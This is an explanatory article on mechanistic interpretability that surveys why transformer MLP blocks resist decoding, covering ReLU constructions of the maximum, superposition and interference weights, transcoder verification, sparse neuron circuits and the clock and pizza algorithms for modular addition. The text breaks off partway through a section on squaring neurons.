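# Why MLP blocks in small transformers are hard to decode, and why some studies limit the operations they use

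## What an MLP block computes and what it means to decode it

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts something about it, most often the next symbol. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers also train much smaller transformers on toy problems, such as sorting a list or adding two numbers, to find out how a transformer arrives at its answers. This kind of reverse engineering is called mechanistic interpretability.

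Each layer of a standard transformer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Researchers can often follow attention by looking at it, but reverse engineering tends to stall at the MLP block. Anyone with the model file can print every number in the block, but it is hard to work out from those numbers what the block does. Some researchers therefore allow only a short list of elementary operations, either in the network or in the explanation of it, so that other people can check whether the explanation is right.

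### The parts of a small transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed list, such as pieces of words in a language model or digits or letters in a toy problem. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Each position then has one running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible answer.

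Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions to the stream h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(Most models also rescale the vector before each step. The equations leave this out.)

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can attend to, takes the weighted average of information stored there, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. This moves information between tokens. The MLP block instead applies the same weights at every position, and its output at each position depends only on the vector there. In a network that adds two numbers, for example, attention can bring both numbers to the position of the equals sign, where the MLP then does most of the combining.

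### The formula, and what a neuron is

The classic MLP block computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position. The matrix W₁ turns it into a longer list of hidden numbers, and b₁ adds a constant to each. The function σ acts on each hidden number separately. W₂ then maps the list back to the length of the stream, and b₂ adds a constant to each entry. In the original transformer, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

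Apart from σ, the formula contains only multiplication and addition. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix W₂W₁, and the block would be one linear map with one weight for each pair of input and output entries. With the ReLU between them, the matrices can't be merged this way.

A neuron is one hidden unit of the block: its incoming weights, its nonlinearity and its outgoing weights. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 paper on how language models do arithmetic, splits the block into a sum over neurons, which with the constants put back reads

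MLP(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ + b₂

where kᵢ is a row of W₁ and vᵢ a column of W₂. Neuron i measures how far x points along kᵢ and, if the result is positive, adds that multiple of vᵢ to the stream. So a single neuron is easy to describe. The block is a sum of hundreds or thousands of them. According to Elhage and colleagues, a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and MLP blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The second figure follows from the first: with a stream of d entries the two MLP matrices contain 8d² weights, against 4d² for the matrices of the attention heads.

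Recent language models mostly use a gated variant of the MLP block, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes. It has a third matrix and multiplies two lists of hidden numbers entry by entry before the final projection. The plain ReLU block is simpler but still hard to decode.

### One function, two weight tables

Suppose a block receives two numbers, x and y, and has to return the larger. One recipe is

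max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The maximum of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If x is larger, the second term adds the difference; otherwise it adds nothing. The block cannot output y directly, because every path through it passes through a ReLU, which would turn a negative y into zero. It can instead compute y as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), which brings the total to three neurons. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) starts from this construction.

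A different recipe starts at the midpoint of the two numbers and goes up by half the gap between them:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

The gap takes two neurons because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The midpoint takes two more, for the same reason that y did. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) uses this four-neuron version. The table below shows both networks in full, with every constant set to zero. Its last two columns give what each neuron adds to the output for two pairs of inputs.

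| Neuron | Weight on x | Weight on y | Outgoing weight | Adds at x = 3, y = 5 | Adds at x = −1, y = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| **Network A, total** | | | | **5** | **−1** |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4 | 0 |
| B2 | −1 | −1 | −½ | 0 | −2.5 |
| B3 | 1 | −1 | ½ | 0 | 1.5 |
| B4 | −1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| **Network B, total** | | | | **5** | **−1** |

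In the row where x = 3 and y = 5, neuron B1 computes 3 + 5 = 8, the ReLU leaves 8 unchanged, and the outgoing weight halves it to 4. The algebra covers every pair of numbers, whereas two examples alone would prove little.

It would take some work to recognize from network B's rows alone that it computes a maximum, because none of its neurons holds x, y, or the larger of the two. Yet network B is about as easy to decode as an MLP gets. A person chose its weights, they are round numbers, and each input entry carries one named quantity. In a trained network, the weights are arbitrary decimals, and the quantities usually lie along directions in the stream that don't line up with single entries. More than two weight tables can also compute the same function.

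A layer adds its MLP block's output to the residual stream, so the layer can compute a maximum even when the block alone does not. If the entry the block writes to already holds y, the block needs only the single neuron ReLU(x − y), because y + ReLU(x − y) = max(x, y).

The arithmetic quickly becomes complicated as inputs are added. An MLP block has one hidden layer, which is enough to compute the maximum of two numbers exactly. Myrisiotis reports that three to twelve numbers require two hidden layers, and that two are enough. For six numbers, Myrisiotis gives a network with 17 neurons in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second, in which every weight is a multiple of 1/6. A computer search found the identity behind this network. Earlier computer-assisted work had already established that two layers are enough for six numbers, and the paper adds an argument that a person can follow for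 why the terms in that identity cancel to leave the maximum. The argument takes several pages of proof, even though the function was already known and every weight is a simple fraction.

### Three things people call an explanation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes what the model does. The feature-map of an MLP block is the function that turns the features entering the block into the features leaving it.

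The crudest explanation of a block is a full input-output table. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the table for their maximum has 10,000 rows. It is complete and correct, but it doesn't explain why any input produces its output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, rate this kind of brute-force evaluation as "zero understanding" of how the MLP works internally. A full table is also impossible when there are too many inputs to list.

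A feature description, such as "the block takes two numbers and outputs the larger," is shorter. It is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't explain how the neurons compute the output. Yip and colleagues point out that this explanation was missing for some time for the most closely studied small transformers, those trained on modular addition. Earlier researchers had identified the features going into and coming out of the MLP, and some had confirmed the connection between them by running every input.

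The remaining kind is a neuron-level account. In network A, neuron A1 computes how much x exceeds y, while A2 and A3 pass y through. In network B, two neurons compute the midpoint between x and y, and two compute half the gap between them.

Networks A and B have the same input-output table and the same feature description. They differ only in their neuron-level accounts, and an experiment can detect that difference. When the inputs are 7 and 2, deleting A1 makes network A return 2, while deleting B3, the neuron in network B with the same incoming weights, makes network B return 4.5. Knowing only that each block returns the larger number would not be enough to predict either result.

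Decoding an MLP therefore means stating its feature-map in a form shorter than its weights or its full input-output table, with evidence that the network works that way. For a full decoding, that evidence must extend to the neurons. The description must be short because a copy of the weights also accounts exactly for every neuron but explains nothing. Yip and colleagues want more than a feature description because an uncompressed MLP leaves many free parameters in the interpretation, which make it harder to detect anomalous behaviour or give worst-case guarantees.

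### Why attention is easier to look at

An attention head's pattern is a table with a row and a column for each position, and the weights in each row add up to one. A heat map of the pattern may show at a glance that the head always attends to the previous token. Once the pattern is fixed, the rest of the head is linear, so its matrices can be multiplied together. Elhage and colleagues used this to turn one-layer transformers without MLPs into readable tables, whose entries show, for example, that if one token came earlier and another is the current token, a certain third token becomes more likely to come next.

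The same researchers warn that a head's attention pattern can mislead, because the head may depend on information that an earlier head has moved into place, and the pattern does not show this. Still, the pattern gives a picture of what the head does, and the MLP has nothing comparable. Printing its neuron activations produces a long list of unlabeled numbers. Many of the neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which researchers commonly attribute to superposition (the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons).

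Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of the models they analysed because "the MLP portions have been much harder to get traction on." In a note added in 2023, co-author Chris Olah called this omission the paper's biggest weakness. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, still counts the MLP among the least understood parts of the transformer. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an attention layer can usually be interpreted directly, whereas "the MLP is hard to interpret".

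However, neurons are a more promising unit of study than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, they found small sets of neurons that stood for recognisable steps, such as getting from a city to its state. These results identify which neurons matter and what some of them stand for, which is closer to describing features than to explaining how the neurons' weights produce the answer.

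### Primitive operations and RASP

A primitive operation is a simple function that can be used to build an explanation, such as equality, maximum, addition or a small lookup table. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) test primitives from a library as replacements for a trained MLP. One of these, "hard-max", replaces the largest entry of a vector with 1 and every other entry with 0.

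*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its select and aggregate instructions together pick out positions and average the values there, as an attention head does. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry of a sequence, represent the MLP.

Writing a transformer as a RASP program does not by itself decode its MLP blocks. Weiss and colleagues put no meaningful restriction on the elementwise operations, because an MLP with enough neurons can approximate practically any function. A program line that applies an arbitrary function f at each position therefore just relabels the MLP. The line becomes informative when f has to come from a short list. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) observed in *Learning Transformer Programs* that RASP offered a way to turn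 programs into transformers but no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a program.

Even a successful match to a primitive does not show how the neurons compute the result. For example, replacing either network A or network B with the operation "maximum" leaves every output unchanged. This is good evidence for a short feature-map, and anyone can check it, but it leaves open whether the neurons compute the maximum by adding to y or by starting from the midpoint.

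## Theory: why the weights do not show the function

The weights of an MLP block completely determine its function, but they do not provide a short description of it. Researchers have offered several reasons for this, based either on theorems about what a network of a given shape could compute or on measurements of trained networks. These two kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

### The ReLU stops the matrices from merging

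Yip and colleagues calculate how much longer a description becomes because matrices with a ReLU between them cannot be merged into one. A chain of k matrices, each m by m, takes m² numbers to describe without ReLUs, however long the chain is, and k·m² numbers with them. For two 100 by 100 matrices, that is 10,000 numbers without the ReLU and 20,000 with it.

The second figure is slightly too high because each of the 100 hidden neurons has one redundant number. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, since ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). More importantly, k·m² is the description length for an arbitrary network of that shape, and a trained network may compute something much simpler. Yip and colleagues went on to compress a trained MLP by interpreting its neurons as steps in a numerical integral.

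Another way to measure the effect of the ReLU is to count linear pieces. A neuron is off where its input kᵢ · x + bᵢ is negative and on where it is positive. The neurons therefore divide the input space into regions in which no neuron switches, and the block applies one linear formula in each region.

With two inputs, each neuron's switching boundary is a straight line across a plane. The nth line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into at most n pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from a single region, 512 neurons can therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 131,329 regions. For d neurons and an m-dimensional input, the maximum is

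C(d,0) + C(d,1) + … + C(d,m)

where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of d. A ReLU block with the dimensions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model (768 inputs and 3,072 neurons), could have more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions.

Real networks can have far fewer regions than the maximum. Four neurons on two inputs could make 11 regions, but Network B from the previous section, which uses four neurons to compute the maximum of x and y, makes only four because its boundaries coincide in pairs. Across those four regions it uses just two formulas, "x" and "y". If every constant bᵢ is zero, all the lines pass through the origin, so 512 of them make at most 1,024 wedge-shaped regions. The number of possible inputs also limits how many regions a network can use. The main modular-addition network in Yip and colleagues' study has 512 neurons but only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so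 it uses at most 3,481 regions. A region-by-region description can still be too long to be practical, but a shorter description of another kind may exist.

Complexity theory gives a more general version of the argument. *Hard to Explain* (2024) compares how hard it is to answer formal questions about the decisions of different model types, including single-neuron perceptrons and MLPs. Within a standard family of complexity classes, MLPs always belong to the hardest class, because an efficient procedure can turn any Boolean circuit (a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates) into an MLP. A method that could explain every MLP would therefore also have to explain every such circuit, including those designed to be difficult. This result applies to MLPs as a class and does not establish how hard any particular trained MLP is to explain.

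### Features that overlap

When a model holds more features than it has dimensions (superposition), the features cannot all lie at right angles to one another, so they overlap.

Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, as arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the stored vector points along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the right answer. If the first two features are active together, their readings are ½ instead of 1. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together.

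The same overlap affects the weights. Suppose the network only has to copy each feature from input to output. The natural table of weights between features would have a 1 from each feature to itself and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrix that writes the features into the plane by the matrix that reads them out gives a table with −½ in place of every 0, so six of the nine weights connect unrelated features.

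More training would not solve this, because a table that passes through two dimensions has at most two independent rows, and the natural table has three. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this effect "weight superposition" and the unwanted connections "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic.

Olah and colleagues trained toy networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active about 2% of the time. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the weights that the task needed were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests a way to tell the two kinds apart. But in a harder toy task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of connections to learn, needed weights and interference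 weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have been enough. The researchers ask readers to trust these results about as much as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Interference weights in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the effect in a one-layer transformer they had trained on ordinary text and code. The model has 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. To describe the MLP, they trained a transcoder, a wider network that approximates the MLP's output with only a few of its own units active at a time. They then multiplied out the matrices to get explicit weights among input tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. This expanded the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million "virtual" weights.

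For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it therefore makes the prediction worse. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN". The example does not depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the direct path bypasses the MLP and connects input tokens to output scores, which both have known meanings.

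Weights that pass through the MLP showed the same problem. One transcoder feature responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest output weights are on pieces of Arabic script. In other cases the large weights were informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on characters and punctuation that occur in it. The size of a weight therefore gives some indication of its importance, but not a reliable one.

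Turner and colleagues then ranked the virtual weights by how much each one changes the model's output probabilities. Deleting the lowest-ranked 70% raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (their unit of prediction error), compared with a final training loss of about 3.33. Deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Cutting the virtual weights down to roughly the original 2.9 million badly damaged the predictions.

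In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% helped the model at least slightly on average, so ranking them better would probably not shrink the table much further. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features is needed. The same network could look dense in one set of features and sparse in another, and several features in their transcoder still had more than one meaning.

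Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that the network has more features than neurons.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Shuffling the neurons of a block, or rescaling them as above, is harmless because it changes the weights but not the explanation of how the neurons work. Networks that compute the same answers in different ways are a bigger problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied how much networks can differ in this way on a simple task.

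Their task uses strings of balanced brackets of several types, such as "[()]", nested up to a fixed depth. The model has to predict which bracket can come next. A programmer would usually solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top, removing it when its partner arrives, and checking the top to see which closing bracket is allowed. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attended to the last unmatched opening bracket and so seemed to work like a stack.

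Wen and colleagues consider two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a model can be optimal for strings of every length only if the two brackets of every matched pair cancel each other out in the second layer's attention. Inserting the same matched pair into a string many times should not affect which closing bracket is allowed next. But if each pair left even a small remainder, enough pairs would outweigh the information about the last unmatched bracket, and the prediction would fail.

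Conversely, if the pairs cancel and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, the rest of the model can be chosen to make it optimal. Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including a uniform one in which every position attends equally to itself and everything before it. A heat map of that pattern would show nothing about brackets. In the general construction, a six-layer feed-forward network computes the last unmatched bracket from attention's output. The attention pattern can therefore look uninformative while the MLP does the difficult part of the computation, although this MLP is deeper than the standard block, which has a single hidden layer.

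In a separate theorem, Wen and colleagues show that one can approximate any transformer by setting some weights to zero in a much larger random one. As a consequence, for any single matrix in the large network, there are two ways of deleting weights that produce different functions but leave that matrix identical, so inspecting that matrix alone could not reveal which function the network computes. The theorem does not cover inspecting all the matrices together, and it applies to networks made by deleting weights from random ones, which ordinary training might never produce.

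Wen and colleagues therefore also trained small two-layer models on the task. All of them predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but most did not develop the stack-like pattern. Across 40 random starts, two models' attention patterns on a test string differed by 2.20 on average, on a measure where purely random patterns differ by 2.85. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. They suggest that the tighter architecture allowed fewer solutions. So the ambiguity occurs in ordinary training, but it depends heavily on how much freedom the designer leaves. They also state that their results do not contradict research that traces a circuit through a whole model.

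An MLP can be ambiguous even when researchers examine all of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a small MLP trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An exhaustive search found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each was consistent with 535.8 assignments of logic gates to its parts. XOR is an extreme case because its truth table has only four rows, so matching all of them is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

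### What the September 2026 result proves

The formal result in Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* is about stand-ins, such as transcoders, that researchers read in place of the original MLP. It gives a way to certify how far a stand-in's output can be from the MLP's. The paper does not prove that nobody can interpret MLPs, though its title might suggest that.

The certificate covers one layer and a box of possible inputs, meaning a range for each entry of the residual-stream vector. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder T δ-equivalent to the MLP on a set of inputs if, for every h in the set,

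‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest difference in any single entry of the output. A box contains infinitely many vectors, so the algorithm cannot test each one. Instead, it computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible difference and checks whether that region fits within δ of zero. The theorem shows that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any δ it certifies is a valid bound for every vector in the box. The running time grows with the square of the stream's width times the number of transcoder units, which is fast enough for real language models.

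The algorithm may fail to certify a small δ even when the true difference is small, because the containing region can be too large. For example, let x and y lie between 0 and 1. Bounding y + ReLU(x − y) one term at a time gives an upper bound of 2, since each term is at most 1, but the expression equals the larger of x and y, which never exceeds 1. Ladner and Althoff's method avoids some of this overestimation by keeping track of shared inputs, but it still has to over-approximate each nonlinearity. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so practical tools use looser bounds to run faster.

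To find out whether a large bound reflects a real difference, the researchers also searched for inputs on which the two networks disagree. In GPT-2, both the certified upper bound and the disagreement they found grew in later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there. The gaps were generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, which only have to reproduce the residual stream. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with verification in mind cut its certified bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 across the box. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym.

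A small certified δ rules out large errors in the stand-in's output within the box, but the stand-in may still work differently from the MLP. For example, networks A and B from the previous section are δ-equivalent with δ = 0 on every box, yet their neurons compute different things. A large δ means that this particular stand-in is poor, but a better one may exist. So far, the guarantees cover only single layers. Ladner and Althoff would like to chain them through a whole model, but the boxes were still about five times too small for the GPT-2 autoencoder they examined most closely.

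### Sparse circuits in trained networks

None of these theorems shows that training produces the hard cases. A block could have very many linear pieces and still use only a few neurons for any given task. There is now good evidence that language models often do something like this.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Meta's Llama3-8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ranked the neurons in the later half of the model by their effect on the answer, kept the top 200 in each layer (about 1.5%), and set the others to their average activation. The model still answered correctly. Many of the neurons they kept followed recognisable rules. One, for example, was active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The answer came from many small effects of this kind, and no single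 neuron determined it.

An automated test matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. The test was fairly lenient, since it counted a match when the overlap between the inputs that activated a neuron and those the rule predicted exceeded 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues also used only problems that the model gets right, so their account covers its successes better than its mistakes. Even if most of the neurons are readable, a list of 3,200 per operation is a long explanation for simple arithmetic.

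The work by Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, discussed in the previous section, helps explain why some earlier studies found neurons unpromising. Those studies looked at the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the structure of the block. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units in the hidden layer, but nothing similar singles out individual entries of the output.

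Using a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, researchers identified about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that reproduced the model's preference between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly when all other neurons were held at their average. This circuit was about as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they identified 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or reversing a group's activity changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

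The connections between neurons were less compact. On the agreement task, recovering just over 80% of the model's behaviour took about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

These findings are compatible with superposition. A neuron can have one clear role in subject-verb agreement and unrelated roles elsewhere, and an experiment on agreement alone would not reveal the others. The table of virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' model stayed dense because it had to account for everything the model does. Training a network on a single small task avoids much of this difficulty, because studying that task covers everything the network was trained to do, and a computer can often run the network on every possible input.

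## Reverse engineering by hand: networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is the small task that researchers have studied most often when reverse engineering networks by hand. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, or (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1.

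With p = 113, there are only 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs, so a computer can quickly run a network on all of them. Researchers can withhold most of the pairs during training, and a network that still gets those right must have learned more than a list of answers. The network must also use a nonlinear component, because a purely linear network cannot do modular addition. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that their small transformers quickly memorized the training pairs, did badly on withheld pairs for a long time, and then abruptly started getting them right. They called this grokking, and other researchers wanted to know what changed inside the network.

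### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the account that later studies extend or dispute. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo p = 113. The network has a residual stream of 128 entries, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and it answers at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 passes. Accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until about the 10,000th pass and then rose to nearly 100%.

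According to their account, the network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so counting from 0 up to p goes around the circle k times. The network stores this position as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). It then combines the positions of a and b by the rules for adding angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

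Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This score is highest when c equals a + b mod p. The final step needs no nonlinearity, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can serve as weights. The difficult step is combining the positions, which requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

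For example, take p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and the single frequency k = 1. Each step of 1 is a turn of 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angle-addition rules give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588, which is the point at 144°, where the number 2 is. The score is 1 for c = 2, 0.309 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −0.809 for c = 0 and c = 4. The network answers 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

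With p = 113, a single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies separates it from the right answer. The trained network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### The evidence, and the missing step

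Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the answer scores was almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the answer scores.

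They also fitted each neuron separately with a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Such a formula can contain products like cos(wa)cos(wb) as well as single terms like cos(wa). It explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

A good fit does not prove that the network relies on the fitted pattern, so the researchers also changed the network and measured its loss on withheld pairs.

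| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' values with their quadratic formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' values | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key-frequency parts of the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

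The last row is the most informative because it shows that the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Uniform guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. The improvements in the middle rows suggest that what the account leaves out is mostly noise, but the original loss was already so small that these improvements make no practical difference.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starts each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. The cosines fit some networks better than others. In one network, trained on 80% of the pairs, they explained only 64% of the variance in the scores, although the network answered almost every question correctly.

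None of this explains how the neurons produce products, since a ReLU neuron's formula does not multiply a by b. Attention can multiply, because a head's weights depend on a and b and so do the vectors it averages. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that did this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads only amplified the input waves, so on this account the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the MLP. The quadratic formulas describe the neurons' outputs but do not derive them from the ReLU. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) called this result previously unexplained in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

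### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the rotation algorithm the "clock" and reported that similar networks often use a different one. The study used p = 59 and compared ordinary attention with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Constant attention can add the two positions but cannot multiply them.

The alternative algorithm, the "pizza", starts from the midpoint between the two positions. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the midpoint lies in the direction 252°, halfway between 216° and 288°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, the same direction as 144°, which is the position of 2. Pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre, and doubling gives the same answer for both. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, and its midpoint is at 72°, directly opposite 252°, which also doubles to 144°. Each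 answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

Doubling an angle sounds as if it needs multiplication, but absolute values come close, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. An absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. Zhong and colleagues give a recipe with four absolute values, or eight neurons, whose score for each answer is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

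The second factor is the clock's score. The extra first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle, which is cos 36°, or 0.809, in the example. The table shows the scores for 3 + 4 mod 5, with the eight-neuron recipe worked out in the last row.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | −0.809 | 0.309 | **1.000** | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Pizza formula | −0.655 | 0.250 | **0.809** | 0.250 | −0.655 |
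| Pizza from absolute values | −0.519 | 0.176 | **0.628** | 0.212 | −0.497 |

All three give 2, but the pizza's lead is smaller. It shrinks further as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint approaches the centre and its direction becomes hard to determine. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a constant-attention network with only one circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three circles, it reached 91.4% and an ordinary-attention network reached 100%.

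Only the pizza's scores should depend on the difference between a and b, so the extra factor can be used to tell the two algorithms apart. With one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, against about 75% for the clock formula. The researchers also nudged the embeddings of a and b and compared the effects on the scores. The effects were nearly identical in the constant-attention network (99% similarity) but not in the ordinary one (33%).

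This evidence comes from listing the network's outputs and checking the formulas against all 59³ = 205,379 scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by this output pattern rather than by its circuit, partly because the circuits in trained networks were more complicated than the eight-neuron recipe. How the neurons produced the pattern remained an open question until Yip and colleagues proposed that they numerically approximate an integral.

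In many networks neither algorithm was clearly present. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention ranging from constant to ordinary, and only 34% passed their strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings of the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves. The researchers left these for later work.

### Squaring neurons and voting neurons

The missing multiplication is easy to supply if the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for such a network, with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the sum:

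(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B)

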